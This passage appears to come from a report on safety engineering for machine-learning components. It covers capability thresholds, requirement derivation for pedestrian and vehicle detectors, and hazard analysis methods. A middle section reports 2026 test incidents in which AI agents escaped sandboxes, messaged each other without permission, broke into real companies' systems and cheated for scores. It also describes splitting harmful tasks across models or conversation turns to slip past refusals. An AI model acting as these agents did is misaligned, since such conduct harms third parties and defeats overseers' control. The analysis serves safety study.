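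Narayanan and Kapoor also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. They accept that studying the model makes sense when the concern is that people rely too much on its advice, and they mention an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers to questions about elections.

### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the place where people will use it. In upstream safety, the developers of large general models assess a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The protections a humanoid robot needs depend on where it works. In a care home, it needs limits on how hard it can press, because the residents are frail and move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at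 risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot before they approach.

Traditional engineering also does upstream work. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a "safety element out of context", a part whose final use has not been decided. One of the three researchers advised on such a part, a flat electric motor. A manufacturer could fit one to the rear axle, one to each wheel, or some combination of these. Covering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor.

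Upstream tests also produce figures that are hard to interpret without a context. Evaluations may report that tens of per cent of attempts to talk a model past its refusals succeed, while engineers in other industries may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues say that the first figure looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on the use. A model that helps children write stories and one that advises on drug doses could have the same figure.

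They still want downstream engineers to use upstream results as a list of ways a model tends to go wrong, though they admit that this link between the two kinds of analysis is speculative. For example, if a developer reports that a model performs worse on inputs unlike its training data, the builders of a self-driving car can ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an unsafe path.

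### Capability thresholds

The main upstream tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer considers extra protection necessary. At the time of McDermid and colleagues' paper, Google DeepMind had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. None of these capabilities is a hazard in the engineering sense, because an autonomous model might attack a power station or do something harmless. McDermid and colleagues compare them to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

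A threshold is also like the bursting pressure of Leveson's gas tank. Engineers can measure that pressure without knowing where the tank will stand, and they need it to choose the valve.

OpenAI followed this order with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it wrote that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities" and required monitoring whenever they used tools. In September it assigned Astra the "Critical" level and restricted its cyber functions. The level describes what the model can do, and the monitoring and restrictions change the system without changing that ability.

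Even the capability level isn't strictly about the model alone. The newsletter Platformer quotes OpenAI's definition, which concerns a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws of every severity. A model without tools can only produce text, so testers who measure capability have to build a system around it. They choose one that brings out as much of the model's ability as possible.

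Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 2026, are one model with different safeguards, so an assessor can sort questions by whether the answer could differ between the two. Testers can determine from the model alone whether it can find a certain kind of software flaw, because both products use the same underlying model. But an anonymous customer might be able to get help with an attack from one product and not the other, so testers must examine each product to answer that question.

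Safeguards can also fail without any change to the model. Tom's Hardware describes how unauthorised users reached a restricted Mythos model after a chain of breaches in other companies' tools. Tests with the safeguards off are therefore useful even to an assessor who never intends to run the model that way, because they indicate what an intruder might obtain.

### Safe models in combination

Testing each model separately can still underestimate what an attacker could do. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself. An attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker then gives the openly malicious parts, which are often easier, to a weaker model that doesn't refuse them. Later models are more capable than the ones they tested, but the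 reasoning doesn't depend on which models an attacker uses.

An attacker can split a task between messages as well as between models. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites red-team tests in which people spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking turns of one conversation. A test that scores each reply separately would miss this. The paper, a perspective piece with no new measurements, extends the point to models with persistent memory, where something stored in one session can alter behaviour in a later one.

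Combining models can weaken protections too. If a developer uses a second model to check the first, and both learned from the same data, they may have the same blind spots, as Ariane 5's two identical units did. Testing the models separately would not reveal this, because each would score well.

### Agents that change their own context

So far, people have arranged the context around a component that can't change it. A pedestrian detector, for example, can't disconnect the robot's bumper. But an agent, meaning a language model that acts repeatedly through tools such as a command line, may be able to alter the network, files and other programs around it. This is the most serious difficulty in establishing safety from the context alone.

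In Jackson and Zave's formula, W is the set of assumptions about the world, which might include "the agent has no access to the internet". Engineers can check such an assumption for an ordinary component by inspecting its surroundings, but an agent's own behaviour can make W false, so they also have to know what the model can do and tends to do. Multiplying failure rates, as for the robot's detector and bumper, also becomes unreliable, because an agent that looks for a way round one protection is likely to look for a way round the next.

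In July and August 2026, three organisations reported that agents had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the largest case, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them), reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

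METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so these figures are approximate.

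Together, the agents achieved things that METR thinks none could have achieved alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. This goes further than the 2024 result on combinations, because no human attacker divided the work. Tests of single agents would have underestimated what the group could do.

### How the surroundings failed

The system around OpenAI's models failed in several ways. The company had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also contained many tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

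According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A monitoring system protects people only if someone acts on its alerts, and testing the model would not have shown whether staff would do so.

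After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. If this result holds up, it strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's side, since the drop comes from changing the model's surroundings. However, OpenAI measured this itself, and "can" doesn't specify how often the drop is that large.

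A hundredfold drop in the breakout rate may also be too small. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the production software cut the rate from one agent in 100 to one in 10,000, about three of 30,000 agents would still break out, and one might be enough if it could tell the others how.

### How the models' dispositions mattered

OpenAI also blames the models' dispositions, meaning how they tend to behave when they have a choice. It lists cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. An internal research model was responsible for most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Some agents declined to join and wrote that the others' actions were unethical.

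OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. An engineer who knew how the scorer worked would have seen no reason for the break-in, because the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer.

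A model's dispositions are also hard to separate from its surroundings. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The internal model had trained while a message board and a route to the internet were accidentally open. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. A fault in one system may therefore have helped form a disposition that the model kept in the next system.

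Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and entered the real systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gives the total as six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate combines how often the test environment left a way out with how often a model took it, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

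*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the cause on the system side was a misconfigured test. It also reports that the three models each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. This suggests the models' dispositions mattered, although six runs against three different targets are too few to compare the models fairly.

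The UK government's AI Security Institute has better evidence on this point. It ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute tested seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off. The other five models therefore took no such action under the same conditions.

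The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so no barrier broke in its case. The difference between the models could still reflect ability as well as disposition, since a weaker model may never get far enough to do anything harmful. The most serious action was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. Willison, a software developer, quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

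### Sorting the questions

McDermid and colleagues describe a proposal that offers developers several kinds of argument that an advanced model is safe. Developers can argue that the model could not cause a disaster in any realistic setting (inability), that the surrounding measures would prevent one (control), or that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness). Inability and trustworthiness are claims about the model, while control is a claim about the system.

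The Hugging Face incident shows how each can fail when used alone. Tests of isolated agents would have led to an overstated claim of inability, because the agents pooled their work. The sandbox, which was a control, had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Trustworthiness is hard to establish because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a model that behaves well under one kind of oversight may not behave well under another. They therefore want permission for risky actions to come from outside the model.

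Testers can learn a lot about a model's dispositions from the model alone if they vary the settings widely enough. METR's proposed questions for investigating incidents, as The Decoder lists them, cover both the system (which safeguards were active) and the model (whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs). An assessor can divide safety questions in a similar way before an incident.

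| Where to find the answer | Question | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What is the most it can do? | Good tools, ample computing time, safeguards off, and groups of agents as well as single ones |
| Model | How does it tend to behave across many contexts? | Varied settings, including impossible tasks and instructions from other agents |
| Model | Does it produce material that is harmful in anyone's hands? | The output itself |
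| System | Who can reach a dangerous capability? | Credential checks, account monitoring and the security of suppliers |
| System | How much harm follows from a bad output? | What people and programs do with it, and the protections behind them |
| System | Will someone stop an agent in time? | Working alerts, and staff with the authority to end a run |
| Both | Can an agent get out of its sandbox? | The model's ability and persistence, and the sandbox's flaws |
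| Both | How often will it do damage in this deployment? | Its behaviour with the real software and instructions, and the number of runs |
| Both | Should it refuse a whole class of requests? | How well it can tell requests apart, the share that are malicious, and the cost of each kind of mistake |
| Both | Will a second model catch its errors? | The weaknesses the two models share, and what happens after an alarm |

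## Deriving a component's requirements from the system's hazards

Before anyone can test a component for a particular system, someone has to work out what that system needs from it. Engineers do this from the top down:

1. They name the losses they want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They find out how the component's output could contribute to each hazard.
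3. They allocate to the component a safety requirement that limits this contribution.
4. They translate the requirement into terms they can measure on the component's output.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), sets out steps 3 and 4 for learned components. AMLAS has six stages. The first two produce the requirements, and the other four cover data, training, verification and deployment.

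### The first two stages of AMLAS

Stage 1 mainly uses the results of the system's wider safety assessment. Engineers derive the ML component's requirements from the system's safety requirements and from descriptions of the system's environment, the system's design and the component itself. At this point, a requirement should be the same whether the component is a neural network or a hand-written program. It also depends on what else could catch the component's errors. For example, a cancer-screening model needs a stricter requirement if no clinician examines the images independently.

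AMLAS includes no check that this allocation is right. It records the assumption that engineers have defined the allocated requirements correctly, and leaves the proof to the whole system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A team could therefore follow AMLAS faithfully and still build the wrong component if the hazard analysis missed something.

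In stage 2, engineers turn the allocated requirement into requirements on the model. These always cover performance (such as accuracy) and robustness, which is how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. General scores are not enough because some errors do more harm than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70.

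In Stage 2, experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system whose component meets them. Simulation can reveal that a requirement is too weak before anyone has trained a model. Some requirements are hard to translate into requirements on the model, though. Response time, for example, also depends on the hardware, so engineers can test it only on the integrated component.

### From "stop" to 50 centimetres

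*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through a case that AMLAS later used as an example. A self-driving car travels on British roads in daylight. Its stereo camera takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian it finds.

The requirement on the whole car is that it shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. To keep the case small, Gauerhof and colleagues left out the requirement that the car should not stop unnecessarily, and assumed that nobody steps into the road elsewhere. A car whose detector reported a pedestrian at every crossing would therefore meet the requirement.

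They then allocated to the detector a requirement to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from it. Two further requirements make this more exact. The detector should miss a person in no more than one of five images, and it should place each person within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. They assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h each second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes 25 metres. Braking at 10 km/h per second would give 50 metres, as would a delay of 1.5 seconds before the brakes act, but they mention neither. The longer distance leaves more room to stop but makes detection harder, because a person at 50 metres fills a quarter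 of the image area that she fills at 25 metres.

The limit allows one miss in five images because the car's computing power is scarce, so the network may not identify everyone in every image, and because the next component ignores changes that last for a single image. At 60 km/h the car travels about 56 centimetres between images, so one miss matters little. But if the limit is only an average, the detector could miss a person for two consecutive seconds out of ten, while the car travels 33 metres. Engineers therefore have to state that the limit applies to every run of five images.

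Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50-centimetre tolerance only by citing "an assessment" that it leaves pedestrians a sufficient margin. That is too little, because they also count a person as close to the crossing only if he is within one metre of it, and assume that anyone further away will not cross before the car arrives. Suppose a man stands 80 centimetres from the crossing and the detector places him at 1.3 metres. The detector has met its requirement, yet the car need not stop for him. The planning software could prevent this by stopping for anyone reported within 1.5 metres, though the car would then make more unnecessary stops. Whether 50 centimetres is safe therefore depends on the stopping rule in another component, the planning software.

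The requirement also doesn't specify how often the detector may exceed the limit, and any learned detector will exceed it sometimes. *Vision-based Pedestrian Alert Safety System (PASS) for Signalized Intersections* (2019) uses a limit of 1.5 metres, from the SAE J2945 standard, for a system that broadcasts pedestrians' positions at junctions. That limit applies to one standard deviation, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of them may be larger. The two limits serve different functions, so neither would be a sensible default for the other. To set how often large errors are permitted, engineers need a risk budget, which they divide among the system's hazards.

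Simulations suggest that a tighter limit might not help much. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests that varied the errors in a pedestrian's reported position on an urban road. In some cases, the size of the error made hardly any difference to how much room the car left. In one of these, the car failed even with perfect positions because its decision-making software could not handle the situation. The tests used different scenes and a different driving system, so they do not refute the 50-centimetre limit. But they show that a simulation check could reveal problems that a reviewer reading the requirement would probably miss.

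### The 10 per cent box

Because the neural network outputs boxes, AMLAS translates the requirement to identify pedestrians again, this time into a limit on box size. Every box the model produces shall be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of the system's architecture but do not derive the 10 per cent. Gauerhof and colleagues had listed the same sentence among their requirements for data accuracy, where it would naturally apply to the people who label the images, whereas AMLAS applies it to the model's output.

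The box limit and the position limit do not imply each other. For a person half a metre wide, the box may be only 5 centimetres too wide, which is far stricter than the position limit of 50 centimetres. But if a car with a single camera judges distance from the height of the box, a box 10 per cent too tall would make a person at 50 metres seem about 45 metres away, an error nine times the position limit. A stereo camera can avoid this by comparing its two views. The box limit also covers only the boxes that the model draws, so a model that draws no boxes meets it.

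AMLAS therefore adds examples of other requirements, such as detecting any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating features within 5 pixels. The physical length that 5 pixels cover depends on distance. If the camera's 1,280 pixels span 50 metres at the crossing, 5 pixels cover about 20 centimetres there, but only 4 centimetres when the car is 10 metres away. Engineers must also decide which part of a person the position refers to, and AMLAS suggests the part nearest the roadway.

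Hawkins and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, but other engineers have adopted them. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole of AMLAS to an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and believe they were the first to do so independently of its developers. They adapted the 50 centimetres from the crossing case, reused the 93 per cent from AMLAS's example and tested their detector against both. Testing whether a detector reaches 93 per cent does not establish that 93 per cent is enough to make the system safe.

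Borg and colleagues also found a requirement that was not on any list. They chose among trained models with a formula that combined several quality measures into one score, and its weights determined how to trade one kind of error against another. They therefore advise the whole team to agree on the formula.

### Three ways to look for hazards

Gauerhof and colleagues began with a rule for the car, so someone must already have recognised the hazard behind it. One way to find hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed from her view of safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, look for unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook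 on the four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command to brake at the crossing, they are:

- **Missing:** the car does not brake while someone is crossing.
- **Harmful when given:** the car brakes hard at an empty crossing with a lorry close behind.
- **Badly timed:** the car brakes too late.
- **Wrong length:** the car releases the brakes before the person reaches the pavement.

The analysts then look for causes, including ones in which nothing has failed. Suppose the planning software brakes only after five detections in a row and restarts its count after each miss. If the detector misses every fifth image, as its requirement allows, the count never gets past four and the car never brakes, even though both components meet their specifications. An analyst who asks why the brake command might be missing has a good chance of finding this, and can then require the planning software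 to keep its count after a single miss.

STPA is a worst-case method, so it does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Its diagram of commands and feedback also contains little about how a neural network errs. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because STPA's usual steps correspond to parts that engineers designed, and a trained network contains no such parts.

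Failure mode analysis works from the bottom up, with analysts listing the ways a component can fail and tracing the effects of each. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies a version of this to a pedestrian detector, linking each class of error to a weakness in the model, the cause of that weakness, and measures against it. This leads analysts to details that a control diagram omits, such as a difference between the training data and conditions on the road. The paper also recommends working backwards from failures found in validation. Failure mode analysis helps less with the restarted count, because neither component has failed.

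Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, proposed a method that covers harmful outputs whether or not they are failures. They ask whether an output is accurate or in error, and whether developers had expected such behaviour from their tests. The two questions give four modes:

- **Expected and accurate:** a lane-keeping system locates lane markings precisely, but they are old ones that roadworkers have replaced.
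- **Expected with error:** sensor errors make the lane boundary seem further away than it is.
- **Unexpected and accurate:** a drone has learned to bank left to avoid collisions, which usually works. When it meets another aircraft head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right.
- **Unexpected with error:** a detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

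The case of the man whom the detector places at 1.3 metres belongs in the same category as the old lane markings, because his reported position meets the accuracy requirement but is still dangerous. The classification also suggests remedies. Developers can prevent much of the expected kind with better training data, while the unexpected kind requires monitors and backups around the model.

As with the Mars lander, what counts as an error depends on the specification. If the specification asked for the markings currently in force, the first example would clearly be an error. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they leave out interactions with other components. They intend analysts to use the list alongside failure mode analysis.

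| Method | Starting point | Likely find at the crossing | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Commands such as braking | The count that restarts after each miss | Which people the detector misses, and how often |
| Failure mode analysis | Errors in the component's output | Missed pedestrians in dark clothes, and the missing training images behind them | Harm when every part meets its specification |
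| Hazard contribution modes | Accuracy and expectedness of the output | The man placed within the 50 cm limit but outside the stopping zone | Interactions between components |

The methods complement one another, and STPA is the natural starting point because it covers the whole system. Recent studies have applied it to systems other than cars. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses it for a robot that assists with breast screening. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to software with ML components and includes a hazard that arises when a safeguard, a check on a model's output, suppresses correct answers.

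*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced general AI models and identifies eight hazards. One is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. To derive a measurable requirement from that hazard, engineers would first need a measure of how well safeguards "match" a model, which is much harder to define than a distance in metres.

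### The semantic gap

A human driver approaching a crossing judges whether a pedestrian on the kerb wants to cross, using cues such as whether she is watching the traffic or reading her phone with her back to the road. Nobody can specify this judgement completely, so Gauerhof and colleagues replaced it with a distance of one metre, accepting that the car would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the discrepancy between the intended and the specified function a semantic gap. They trace it partly to the complexity of the world and of the system. It also grows when people hand the system decisions that used to rest on intuition or ethical judgement. Hawkins and colleagues argue that society lets a qualified driver or doctor judge what risk is tolerable as each case arises, but the designers of a learned component have to settle much of this in advance.

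Hawkins and colleagues warn that data are a poor substitute for written safety requirements, because accidents are rare and the data contain few examples of them.

Rueß and Burton suggest calculating the component's requirement backwards from the controller. Let *S* be the set of safe states. The requirement on the perception component is then:

for all *x* in *S*: perception(*x*) ∈ wp(controller)(*S*)

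Here wp, the "weakest precondition", stands for all the perception outputs from which the controller keeps the system in *S*. At the crossing, this kind of calculation could replace the unexplained assessment. If the car must stop for everyone within one metre, and the planner stops for everyone reported within 1.5 metres, then an error of up to 50 centimetres in the detector's reported distance is acceptable.

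Rueß and Burton describe this as an initial idea that still needs testing on real systems. It would close the gap between *S* and the component's requirement, but not the gap between *S* and what people mean by "safe", because someone still has to write down *S*.

### Specifying by scenario and data

The National Academies propose specifying the data instead, since they regard a learned component's set of training examples as its specification. Designers should start with a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain with parked cars. For each scenario and each ML component, they should state how much training data the component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary.

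This would fill a gap in the crossing case, where Gauerhof and colleagues require the data to include a "sufficient range" of environments, pedestrians, distances and partly hidden people but don't give a number for any of them.

To find the numbers, designers collect some data, train a trial model and plot its accuracy against the amount of data. Suppose a detector misses 8 per cent of pedestrians in rain after training on 10,000 images and 4 per cent after 100,000. If the trend continues, it will miss 2 per cent after a million and 1 per cent after ten million. The designers might stop at a million and have the car drive more slowly in rain. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a compromise between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system.

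A target chosen this way reflects what the designers have the resources to achieve, and only the hazard analysis can establish whether it is safe. The training data cannot be the whole specification either. Rueß and Burton note that a trained network may give wrong answers even on its own training examples. Engineers could not call those answers errors if the specification contained only the data and no rule that the network must reproduce the examples.

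The National Academies also want several teams to write requirements independently, and they regard close agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. But teams with similar backgrounds may all forget the same scenario.

The catalogue is supposed to be exhaustive, yet the National Academies themselves expect many systems to meet things that nobody foresaw. The car industry's standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, including those caused by insufficient specification. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). A catalogue helps with known hazards. For unknown ones, the National Academies rely on detectors that recognise unfamiliar inputs and on a continuing cycle of new data and retraining.

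### Where the procedure breaks down in practice

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. They recruited them through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. Nine in ten participants discussed the difficulty or practice of breaking requirements down.

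The upper steps of the derivation seem to work. One participant described starting from a goal such as at most one collision in a billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the design. Another could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images, because that depends on how the software works. The developers have to translate one requirement into the other, and with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". The crossing case weakens at a similar point, where it moves from a stopping distance to an assessment and then to a "sufficient range" of data.

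One obstacle is that a change in quality at one step does not cause a proportional change at the next. An engineer can measure an image's sharpness exactly, but the effect of sharpness on a model's accuracy is not linear. Another participant had seen small deviations in ML lead to "complete degradation of the entire system". In such cases, engineers can't divide a permitted error neatly among the camera, the labels and the model.

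The meaning of a label can also be unclear, for example when annotators disagree about which lane the car is in during a lane change. One participant wondered how to measure whether the data included a wide enough variety of children, and said that clients sometimes demand precision that is impossible with the data they supply.

Some participants rejected the top-down procedure for automated driving. One thought it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements", and preferred to start with rough requirements and refine them through tests on the road. AMLAS also allows repeated revision, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But if engineers adjust a requirement until it fits their test results, they need new tests to find out whether the system meets it.

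The companies kept their numerical targets confidential, so the study cannot show whether those targets were better justified than the 50 centimetres. Habibullah and colleagues think the difficulty arises partly because many of the data scientists who build ML components have no background in software engineering. One participant had found it most useful to negotiate directly with the people who use a component's output, because they know what they need from it to meet their own requirements.

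## Writing the specification at the component's interfaces

A component's builders and the people who use its output have to write down what they agree in a form both sides can check. This usually consists of an assumption, which is what must be true of the inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee, which is what the component delivers when the assumption holds. For the delivery robot's detector, the assumption might be that the lens is clean and the pavement is lit, and the guarantee might be that the detector reports every person within ten metres. If mud covers the lens, the guarantee no longer applies, so something else has to protect people on the pavement.

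### Assumptions and guarantees

Both halves must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove them wrong. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reject assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could show that the environment had violated them, so an engineer can't use them to decide when to trust the guarantee.

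Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, write down what a self-driving car's sensing component must do. Let *x* be the car's position along the road, *p* a pedestrian's true position and *p̂* the position that the component reports:

- if *p* is within the sensor's range, then *p̂* − *p* ≤ ε
- if *p* ≥ *x*, then *p̂* ≥ *x*

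The "if" parts are the assumptions. The guarantees are that the component never places a pedestrian more than ε too far away and never places her behind the car when she is in front of it. These guarantees don't limit how much too near it may place her. That error can't make the car hit her, but it can make the car brake for no reason, so a complete specification needs a separate limit on it. Engineers often call such a pair of assumptions and guarantees a perception contract when they use it to prove a whole control loop safe.

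### What the specification has to cover

The input conditions include the weather, the light, the number of images per second and how much of an object the camera can see. A supplier who does not yet know the system has to guess them. Something must also check them while the system runs. Every ML component should have detectors for unfamiliar inputs, and the National Academies also want a detector that recognises when the system has left its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to operate. Both kinds of detector usually rely on learned components and make mistakes, so the specification also needs error rates for their alarms. Engineers can estimate the error rate for unfamiliar inputs by testing on objects they held back from training, but they cannot know before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones the system will encounter.

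The specification needs a separate accuracy figure for each region and class of object, because missing a motorcycle 20 metres ahead is worse than missing a parked van 200 metres away. It also needs to state how long the component takes to report and how the next component receives the time the camera took the image. At motorway speed, a position that is half a second old is off by 15 metres.

The specification must also cover successive outputs, limiting the number of misses in every run of images, as in the pedestrian crossing example. Li and colleagues cite a controller whose safety proof assumes that at most *k* measurements are missing in every window of *m*. Each object must also keep the same identity from one image to the next, or the system can't work out where it is going.

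A component's uncertainty is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. In the National Academies' example, a component predicts a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading and gives a probability of 0.99 that the set contains her true destination. The probability is calibrated if such sets contain the true destination 99 per cent of the time. The National Academies find that ML components need to provide calibrated uncertainty to support decisions by the rest of the system (Finding 3-5). This lets a planner leave more room for a pedestrian whose set of possible destinations is large.

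A component can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, one that always listed every place within 100 metres would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration can also be good on average but poor in some scenarios. Suppose a detector always reports 99 per cent confidence, and is right 99.9 per cent of the time by day and 90.9 per cent at night. If nine-tenths of the driving is by day, the average is exactly 99 per cent, but the error rate at night is about nine times what the reported confidence implies. The specification should therefore require calibration within each scenario.

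Finally, the specification must state what happens when an assumption fails. For instance, the component might mark its output as invalid, and the planner might then slow the car.

### A specification for a vehicle detector

Suppose an automated car drives on dry motorways at up to 108 km/h (30 m/s) and must stop at least two metres short of any stationary vehicle in its lane. The planning software brakes at 6 m/s² once three of the last five images show such a vehicle at a reported distance of 100 metres or less. The figures here and in the table are invented.

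At 20 images a second, with at most one miss in any five, the third report arrives within 0.2 seconds. The detector takes another 0.1 seconds to process an image, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The car travels 18 metres in those 0.6 seconds and then needs 75 metres to stop. With the two-metre gap, the total is 95 metres. The remaining five metres allow for error in the reported distance.

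| Part of the specification | Vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| Input conditions (assumption) | Dry motorway, day or night; speed up to 108 km/h; clean lens; 20 images a second; at least half of the vehicle visible from 100 metres |
| Accuracy by region | In the car's own lane, reports vehicles up to 100 metres away and never overstates their distance by more than 5 metres; in other lanes, by no more than 10 metres |
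| Accuracy by class | Same limits for cars, lorries and motorcycles, each tested separately; may confuse the classes but must still report the vehicle |
| False reports | Reports a vehicle that does not exist in three of five images at most once in 10,000 hours |
| Timing | Reports within 0.1 seconds and attaches the time of the image |
| Successive outputs | At most one miss in any five images; a vehicle keeps its identity and past positions if its class changes |
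| Uncertainty | Gives a range of distances that contains the true one 99 per cent of the time, in each scenario separately |
| When an assumption fails | Marks its output as invalid within 0.2 seconds, and the planner slows the car |
| Permitted failures | Breaks these limits in no more than the share of encounters that the system's risk budget allows |

The assumption about visibility is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the car follows a van, the van swerves, and a broken-down car appears 60 metres ahead. Even if the detector reports the obstacle perfectly, the car will still hit it. The planner therefore has to make the assumption true by keeping further behind vans and slowing before bends. In this way, an assumption made for one component often becomes a requirement on another.

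### Testing whether the specification is enough

The component requirements are adequate if meeting all of them implies that the system requirement is met everywhere in the operational design domain. This is Jackson and Zave's W, S ⊢ R with S divided among several components. Krook and colleagues describe two ways the component requirements can be inadequate.

The component requirements may permit something that the system requirement forbids. If the table limited only the average error in distance to five metres, the detector could sometimes overstate a distance by ten metres. The car would then start to react with 90 metres left, but it needs 93 just to avoid a collision.

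The component requirements may also omit something the system needs. Without the row on timing, a detector that took 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 would still meet all the other requirements, but the car would need 96 metres when it had only 95, and would hit the vehicle.

Excess permissions and missing duties overlap, because a component that is not required to act is permitted not to. It is still worth checking for both, because the checks differ. Reviewers can look for excess permissions by reading the specification, but to find a missing duty they have to start from the system requirement and ask which component fulfils each part of it.

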